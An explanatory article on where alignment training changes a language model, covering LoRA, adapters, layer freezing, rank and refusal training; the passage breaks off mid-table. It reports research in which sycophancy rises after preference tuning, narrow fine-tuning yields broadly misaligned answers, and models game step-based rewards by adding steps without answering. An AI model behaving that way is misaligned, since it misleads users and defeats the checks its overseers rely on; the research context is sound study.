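# Which parts of a language model alignment training changes when most weights are frozen

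## What is trained and what is frozen when a model is aligned?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or decline harmful requests. Alignment training then adjusts the weights so that the model acts as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Many developers freeze most of the weights during this second stage, keeping them unchanged, and train only the small remainder.

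### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to the original token vector and the outputs of earlier layers. What a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

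Each layer starts with attention, which moves information between tokens through several parallel heads. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token so far, and the match between query and key determines how much that token counts. The head then mixes the tokens' value vectors in those proportions and writes the result into the stream. Attention uses four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. The classic MLP has two matrices. Many recent models add a third, called the gate, which brings the layer's total to seven.

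### From base model to aligned model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. Post-training then had three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

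Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it raises $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Preference tuning instead uses comparisons, in which raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model $r$ to these choices. They assume that, for a prompt $x$, raters prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. A constant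 $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible policy for that penalised objective has a known form, and turning the formula around expresses the reward through the policy itself: $r = \beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss:

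$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The ratio inside $h(y)$ measures how much more probable a response has become than it was under the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, when the gap between the two logarithms reaches 10, the loss is 0.31 and the push on that pair is about half as strong as it was at the start. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it also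 falls when both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

Values of $\beta$ do not carry over between versions of the loss. The DPO baseline in *Pref-CTRL* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.1$, while most runs in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) use $\beta = 5$ with a loss that averages over response length.

In RLVR, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model, such as one that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. Each training stage can shift a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do on ordinary prompts, sometimes in unintended ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and remained elevated through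 RLVR.

### Ways to train a small part

These objectives don't specify which weights training can change. In the notation of *Adapters* (2023), a guide to a software library, a developer freezes a set of pretrained parameters $\Theta$ and minimises the loss over another set $\Phi$, which may be newly added or a subset of the original weights.

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation adds new numbers beside an old matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pretrained matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The layer then computes with

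$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is a small whole number that the developer picks before training, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. Only $B$ changes at the first step, because changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero.

If $W$ maps $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers to $d_{\text{out}}$, then $A$ has $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ entries and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, for a total of $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trained parameters. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 weights, a rank-16 LoRA trains $16 \times 8192 = 131{,}072$ parameters, or 0.78% as many. This share grows with the rank, and at rank 2048 $A$ and $B$ together have as many entries as the matrix they modify. In a typical use for alignment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization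 under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies a rank-8 LoRA with $\alpha = 16$ to all seven matrices of a layer in its DPO runs.

A frozen matrix is still used in every calculation, and the error signal still passes back through it to reach the trained parts. Training skips only computing and storing an update for it. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, says LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. The memory savings are larger. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they applied it at rank 4 to the query and value matrices alone, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

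**Inserted adapter modules.** An older method places small new layers in the path of the computation. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put one module after the attention and another after the MLP in every layer. A module shrinks the vector from $d$ numbers to $m$, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ and adds it to the module's own input. That takes $2md + d + m$ parameters, or 135,184 for $d = 4096$ and $m = 16$, close to the LoRA example. The projections start near zero, so an untrained module passes its input through almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues also retrained the small normalisation parameters that rescale the vector in each layer. (Practitioners now use "adapter" for a trained pair of LoRA matrices as well.)

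**Freezing whole layers.** Here the developer trains some of the original layers, freezes the rest, and adds no new weights. As a baseline, Houlsby and colleagues trained only the top $n$ layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. The best choice of $n$ left 52.9% of the network trainable on average across 17 classification tasks, so the trained part need not be small. This method also doesn't limit the rank of the change to a trained layer's weights. For the same text, layers below the lowest trained one compute exactly what they did before, but a frozen layer above a trained one receives different inputs.

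### Merging an adapter into the weights

After training, a developer can merge the update into the model by computing $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and storing the sum in place of $W$. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, and nothing in its file format shows that LoRA was used. Inserted modules can't be merged this way because no single matrix can reproduce their nonlinear step. They also slow the model down, by 20 to 30% when Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium on single short inputs, but by only 2 to 3% on large batches of longer ones.

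Leaving a LoRA adapter unmerged can save memory. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server can hold one base model in memory with many adapters. In DPO, if the frozen weights are those of the SFT model, switching off the adapter gives the reference model, so there is no need to load a second copy.

In theory, merging is exact and can be reversed by subtracting the update to recover $W$, but stored numbers have limited precision. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of an adapter's update is lost when it is merged into NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values lie roughly 0.4 to 0.8% apart, so a weight that changes by less than half that gap rounds back to its original value. The median change in their adapter was 1.5% of one gap. Merging altered only 2.6% of the stored weights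 and erased about two thirds of the update's overall size, and the remainder pointed in a rather different direction from the trained update. In a release of the same model that stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits, 93% of the update was lost.

This update was tiny by design, and merging preserves more of a larger update. In the same run, merging kept 7% of the update early on and 38% by the end. These figures can't be generalized to LoRA as a whole, but they mean that the number of changed weights in a released model can be far lower than the number the update was meant to change.

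### Rank and singular values

Rank sets the limit on what LoRA can learn, and it is also the usual measure for describing weight updates of any kind. A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Take the weight update

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 1)$ comes out as $(3, 3)$, three times as long. The input $(1, -1)$ comes out as it went in. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1. (In most matrices the output also points in a new direction, but the stretching works the same way.) The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, here 2, and the matrix splits into one piece for each:

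$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each piece has rank 1, so its output depends only on the input's component along one direction. The product $BA$ in LoRA is a sum of $r$ such pieces. A rank-1 LoRA could therefore learn the piece with the 1.5s but not the full matrix.

That piece is still a good approximation because it accounts for $3^2/(3^2 + 1^2)$, or 90%, of the squared size of the update. Stable rank measures this with one number, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. Here it is $10/9$, or about 1.1, so this rank-2 matrix behaves almost like a rank-1 matrix.

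A low-rank update can change every weight in a matrix. The piece with the 1.5s, for example, has rank 1 and alters every entry. An update that adds 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix has the full rank of 4096 but alters only 4,096 weights, or 0.02% of them. Update sparsity, the share of stored weights that training leaves unchanged, therefore has to be measured separately from rank.

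### Four meanings of "where is the change?"

Someone who asks where alignment training changed a model may mean any of four things, each with its own test.

- Which weights moved? Subtract the old weights from the new and measure the difference, matrix by matrix.
- Which weights does it suffice to train? Freeze everything else from the start and see whether training still produces the behaviour.
- Which internal activations carry the new behaviour? Copy intermediate vectors from the trained model into a run of the original (activation patching) and see whether the behaviour comes with them.
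- Which changes would undo the behaviour if reversed? Put selected weights back to their old values and leave the rest as trained.

Different ways of testing where training changed a model can give different answers, even in a network of two weights. Let the output be $w_2 w_1 x$ with both weights at 1, and train the network to double its output. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, to about 1.41, although training either one alone, to 2, would have sufficed. The value passed between them is $1.41x$ if both train, $2x$ if only $w_1$ does, and still $x$ if only $w_2$ does, so patching that value gives a different answer in each case. If the behaviour counts as present whenever the output exceeds $1.2x$, then after both weights have trained, restoring either one leaves the output at $1.41x$ and the behaviour stays, while restoring both removes it.

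Transformers have many layers, and each later layer takes the output of earlier layers as input. An earlier layer's effect on a later one depends on the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix, so training can change that effect by changing either matrix.

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, observed the two-weight pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned its last six image layers to recognise patterns in financial charts, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Restoring the attention value and output weights to their original values did not reduce accuracy, but keeping only those updates still gave 82.2% accuracy, which is 81% of the gain. Keeping only the MLP updates preserved 99% of the gain, and restoring the MLP weights lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Either group could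 produce most of the gain on its own, so restoring one group revealed little about how much it could contribute.

The overlap was weaker on the harder task of telling aircraft models apart, where restoring the MLP weights lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. Accuracy also hides partial damage, much as the threshold does in the toy network. Restoring the attention weights shrank the margin by which the right answer outscored the others in all five test settings. CLIP is not a language model, and keeping part of a jointly trained update is a harsher test than training that part alone, because the kept part was never trained to work by itself.

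How far a weight moves during training is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset individual layers of trained image classifiers to their initial values, which ruined the model for some layers and barely affected it for others. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) points out that the layers that could be reset without harm included late ones that had moved a long way.

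A similar mismatch appears in the activations of language models. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations changed, then estimated which components each task depended on. The layers that changed most were not those with the most important components. These tasks are narrow, so the result is only a caution for alignment training.

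Finding the activations that carry a behaviour does not reveal which weights to edit either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. For each fact, they scrambled the subject of the prompt, restored the activations around one layer at a time and noted which layers brought back the right answer. They then edited the MLP weights at various layers to replace the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. The study concerns facts, and a disposition such as refusing harmful requests might behave differently, but the result contradicts the assumption that information should be changed where it shows up.

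Fine-tuning can also restore a model's old behaviour without undoing the weight edit that changed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights researchers had edited along a chosen direction to alter their behaviour. In some cases, further fine-tuning brought back much of the old behaviour with the edit still in place. About 93% of the new update that fell on the edited direction pointed away from the axis that would have cancelled the edit, so the old behaviour must have returned through other weights.

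## How few trained parameters are enough?

For some kinds of training, a rank-1 LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes how, at that rank, the adapter on each matrix computes only one number per token. In a 32-billion-parameter model, rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices of every layer add less than 0.03% to the parameter count. Whether that is enough depends largely on the kind of training signal and the amount of data.

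### Rank 1 in supervised and reinforcement learning

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For each setup, they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the best one. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage.

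Their supervised experiments used two public datasets, one of instruction-following examples and one of worked reasoning. The loss fell along nearly the same curve with high-rank LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed that curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. After that point, their loss kept falling, but more slowly. Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, saw the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

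Batch size and adapter placement mattered as well as rank. On a 10,000-example reasoning set, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the product $BA$ is harder to optimise than a full matrix. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, at rank 256, did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't improve results further.

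In reinforcement learning, a rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as the noise allowed the team to tell. They trained the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data is known to improve its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger run on Qwen3-8B, with harder problems, gave almost identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and LoRAs of different sizes. In both cases the model learned to write longer reasoning and to backtrack from mistakes.

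### The information argument

Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result from a count of the information that training supplies. Their algorithm is a policy gradient method: the model samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the update is

$$G = \text{Adv} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The advantage, Adv, is the response's reward minus the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The second factor depends only on the model and the text it produced, so all of the update's information about which answers are right must come from the advantage. A number with $K$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so a right-or-wrong reward supplies about one bit per response.

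One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems and sampled 32 responses to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or one per response. A rank-1 LoRA on this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research estimated that networks can store around two bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold roughly 6 million bits, almost 20 times that maximum. Even the much larger training run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied only about 5.3 million bits by this count (10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question).

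Example responses contain far more information. A typical dataset has about one bit per token, so 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would hold up to 10 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter could store. But the adapter would need that much capacity only to memorise the data exactly, and learning the general pattern should take less.

Each response provides at most one bit. If the model already answers a problem correctly 90% of the time, each outcome provides 0.47 bits on average, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Counting one bit per response therefore overestimates how much an adapter must store, which only strengthens the case for small adapters. The weaker assumption is that an adapter with enough storage can learn the required behaviour. A rank-1 adapter can respond to only one direction in each matrix's input, so it may be unable to produce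 the behaviour even if it has room for all the bits. Gradient descent may also fail to find a good solution that exists, as the batch-size penalty suggests. The one-bit limit applies only to policy gradients, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm that also learns to predict its surroundings could take in much more per episode.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, found that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with three rewards of different density. If storage were the limit, the denser rewards should have required a higher rank. One reward scored only the final answer, another scored each reasoning step, and the third scored every token by how well it agreed with a larger teacher model. Rank 1 reached 55.0% with the answer reward and 42.7% with the per-token reward, compared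 with 55.3% and 42.0% for full fine-tuning. The per-step comparison uses peak scores because accuracy collapsed to about zero at every rank and in full fine-tuning, as the models learned to add steps without ever giving an answer.

Gernitis concludes that information content does not determine the required rank, but each score comes from 100 test problems and three runs, and the experiment barely tested the adapter's capacity. Each run sampled 1,600 responses of at most 1,536 tokens, for a total of up to about 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly a million parameters. Assuming each parameter stores two bits, even the densest reward, at one bit per token, would provide barely enough information to fill the adapter.

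### Training 13 parameters

A rank-1 adapter is not the lower limit. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink the trained part to a single number. It starts from the split of each frozen matrix $W$ into rank-1 pieces and keeps the two with the largest singular values. The modified matrix is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$

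where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two pieces and each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, and many matrices can share the same ones. Thirteen trained numbers can thus alter weights throughout the model.

Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters and to 95% when they trained 120. Supervised training on example solutions reached 83% and 84% at those sizes and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. After training on harder problems, the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%.

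The information bound is very loose here. The GSM8K run sampled 90,000 responses, which could provide up to 90,000 bits, but 13 parameters in a 16-bit format occupy only 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making answers longer. A comparison between models supports this explanation. Llama 3 needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same accuracy, and it hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Qwen's accuracy before this training is also uncertain, since a second table in the same paper lists it as 88.2% on GSM8K, which would make the gain much smaller.

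Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, even in absolute numbers, to get within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, though, and say the result may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing.

### Failures at low and high rank

In other experiments, very low ranks failed even with verifiable rewards. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning raised its average score from 40.5% to 44.9%. Rank 16 raised it to 43.9%, but rank 1 left it at 40.5%.

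Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison, and the other rates they list are all lower. If LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, this choice could have lowered every adapter's score. It doesn't fully explain why rank 1 trailed rank 16, because Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate varies little with rank. The scores also don't rise steadily with rank, since rank 32 reached only 42.5%, less than rank 16. The experiment shows only that rank 1 can fail under ordinary settings.

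*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) likewise reports that rank 8 failed where rank 256 succeeded, in runs of under a day on a single graphics processor. Full fine-tuning didn't fit in that processor's memory, so the study doesn't show how close rank 256 came to matching it. Even at high rank, models that developers had already trained heavily on mathematics got worse, while ordinary instruction-tuned models improved.

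Too high a rank can also hurt performance. *Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a range of LoRA ranks under GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. At moderate batch sizes, performance dropped sharply once the rank passed a threshold, and the model never recovered. The paper attributes this to the right-or-wrong reward, which gives so little information about how to reach an answer that a high-rank adapter can find degenerate ways to satisfy it without coherent reasoning. Adapters with a built-in structure, which limits the high-rank updates that training can reach, did better than both ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning.

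Full fine-tuning showed a milder form of the same problem. Its updates had a lower effective rank than those of structured adapters with less than 0.6% as many parameters, even though full fine-tuning can change the weights in more directions. The collapse isn't universal, since Gernitis trained stably up to rank 256 with the answer reward. Rank seems to interact with batch size and other settings, and a higher rank isn't automatically safer.

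### Preference rewards

Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers in mathematics, while much of alignment training rewards responses that people prefer. The information argument partly applies to that training too. A reward model's graded score can carry more than one bit per response, but a score with 1,000 distinguishable levels carries at most ten. In the Llama example, ten bits per response would raise the total from 320,000 bits to 3.2 million, which a rank-1 adapter could still hold.

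DPO fits the argument less well. The label on each comparison provides one bit, but the loss also raises and lowers the probabilities of particular texts, which often come from other models. The model can therefore learn things from these texts that it would not learn from its own samples, much as it does from example responses in SFT.

Direct evidence is sparse. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on medical questions, using a second language model to grade each answer against a written rubric. This grade is closer to a preference reward than a correctness check is, because it can reflect completeness,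 style and safety.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a rank-32 LoRA scored 0.295 on a health benchmark and full fine-tuning scored 0.296, both up from 0.266 before training. The LoRA model's answers were less than half as long as the fully fine-tuned model's. In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues averaged the grades of two judges and excluded answers that the judges graded very differently. Full fine-tuning then scored 0.330, while LoRA stayed at 0.295. Language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher grades, which may account for part of that gap. The smallest adapter that would be enough for preference tuning is still unknown, since rank 32 is far above the minimum of rank 1.

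### Refusal training at rank 1

The best evidence that rank 1 can be enough for a safety behaviour comes from supervised training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) started from models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training a model to reason tends to weaken its refusals, and restoring them with further training tends to damage its reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax.

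Each model was trained on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices. A separate safety model judged the responses to 310 harmful requests, and benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding measured reasoning. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept reasoning close to its original level, with some slight drops (such as the 14-billion-parameter model on coding) and some small gains. A second set of harmful requests gave the same pattern. The tests did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

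Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter on the 14-billion-parameter model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning each version reached over ten passes through the data.

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on a mathematics benchmark and came close to the best on a science one. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit.
- **Matrices.** Adapting attention as well as the MLP made little difference. Within the MLP, the up projection (one of the two matrices that expand the vector) was enough by itself and even beat the full MLP on coding. Training only the down projection, which shrinks the vector again, worked noticeably worse.
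- **Layers.** With adapters on the up projections of only 16 of the 48 layers, layers 17 to 32 did best. They matched the use of all layers on mathematics and science and fell slightly behind on coding. Layers 5 to 20 and 25 to 40 both did worse.

The three layer ranges overlap, and none includes the first four layers or the last eight, so this experiment locates the useful layers only roughly. It also measures a trade-off between refusals and reasoning, so a set of layers could do badly because training it fails to teach the model to refuse or because it harms reasoning.

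To explain why LoRA protects reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler model, a single matrix that already performs a base task perfectly and then learns a new one. The two tasks use separate directions of the input. In the new task's data, the directions the base task needs contain only faint noise, which doesn't affect the correct output. Full fine-tuning until the loss stops falling therefore drives the weights for those directions to zero, which erases the base task. With LoRA, training uses the limited rank for the new task first, because that lowers the loss most. The base task is damaged only if there is more rank than the new task needs.

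Let $r_{\text{new}}$ be the rank that the new task requires, $d_{\text{new}}$ and $d_{\text{base}}$ the stable ranks of the two tasks' matrices, and $C$ the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Leaving out terms that become negligible when the noise is small, the results are

$$L_{\text{new}} \ge C\Big(1 - \frac{r}{d_{\text{new}}}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{base}}} \quad \text{if } r \ge r_{\text{new}}.$$

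LoRA thus works well when the new task needs few directions and the base task uses many. With one unit of surplus rank, the base loss is at most 0.8% of $C$ if the base task has a stable rank of 118.5. If the stable rank is 1.2, the limit rises to 83% of $C$, so the base task has almost no guaranteed protection. On this account, refusal is a simple task that uses few directions, while reasoning is more complex and uses many.

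When Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied LoRA refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it no longer gave a good balance between safety and performance on instruction-following tasks. They read this as support for the theory, because following instructions plausibly uses fewer directions than reasoning. But nobody measured how many directions either ability uses. The instruction-tuned model was also much smaller than the others and was tested on different benchmarks, and any of these differences might explain the failure. The finding that rank 1 protects existing abilities therefore applies to reasoning models, and developers can't assume it holds for other models.

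### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Small adapters can also make a model's behaviour much worse. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions rose sharply. However, the effect depended on superficial features of the data. For example, their first results on realigning the model changed once they made the good and bad examples similar in length.

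A higher rank sometimes produces less of this broad misbehaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. At rank 1, 10.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and full fine-tuning produced almost no misaligned answers. The drop is partly because higher-rank models answered in code more often, but the rate also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

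Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code. They propose that training instead strengthens a general misaligned persona already in the model, because this also makes insecure code more likely. An adapter with more capacity could learn the skill separately. This explanation fits the 32-billion-parameter model, but misalignment did not peak at rank 1 in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on the same code.

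The training data matters as well. When Drake and Eberstadt used openly bad medical advice instead of code, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require a low rank. These results show that training fewer parameters doesn't limit how widely a model's behaviour can change.

### What unrestricted training changes

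Full fine-tuning does not necessarily produce a rank-1 update, even when one is enough for the task. LoRA caps the rank of the update, whereas an ordinary training loss does not favour using few directions. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on refusals, the weight updates had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, although rank 1 was enough to teach the same behaviour. The strongest direction therefore accounted for only 1 to 2.5% of an update's squared size in those layers. They suspect that the many other directions caused the harm to reasoning.

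Reinforcement learning may concentrate its useful changes more. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rank-1 part of a full-parameter update recovers most of the gain in reasoning. But the rest of the update remains in the trained model and could affect behaviour that a reasoning test doesn't measure.

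## Which layers and modules have to be trained?

Developers can confine training to one place, such as the first layer, a middle block or the matrix that scores the next token, instead of spreading the trained part over the whole model as TinyLoRA does. Experiments support each choice, but they are hard to compare because they differ in training objective, learning rate and starting model.

### Freezing the lower layers to save memory

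The position of the trained layers affects how much memory and time training takes. The error signal has to travel back from the output only as far as the lowest trained layer, and the layers below that need only the forward calculation. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that memory use and training time depend strongly on depth, and that the number of trained parameters doesn't capture this.

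Some early preference-tuned models kept their lower layers frozen. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs each answer with a quotation. Its developers trained everything except the embedding layers during supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning on human preferences, they froze the first 48 of 80 layers to reduce memory use. They based this on an earlier setup that froze 80% of the layers.

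GopherCite improved with only its top 32 layers being trained. On short factual questions, raters judged 60.9% of its first answers both plausible and supported by the accompanying quotation, up from 50.4% after SFT. On questions that call for an explanation, the share rose from 36.4% to 46.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. There is no matching run with all 80 layers trained, so we don't know how freezing the other 48 layers affected the results.

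### Bottom layers against top layers

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, compared training the bottom layers of a network with training the top layers. They took base versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), gave them SFT on a large set of dialogues, and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a set of single-turn comparisons. In each DPO run they trained only the bottom one or three layers, or only the top one or three, with no limit on the rank of the weight updates.

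A second language model judged the results on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard also reports a win rate, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
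|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.06% | 3.6% | 6.71 |
| Top layer | 4.03% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
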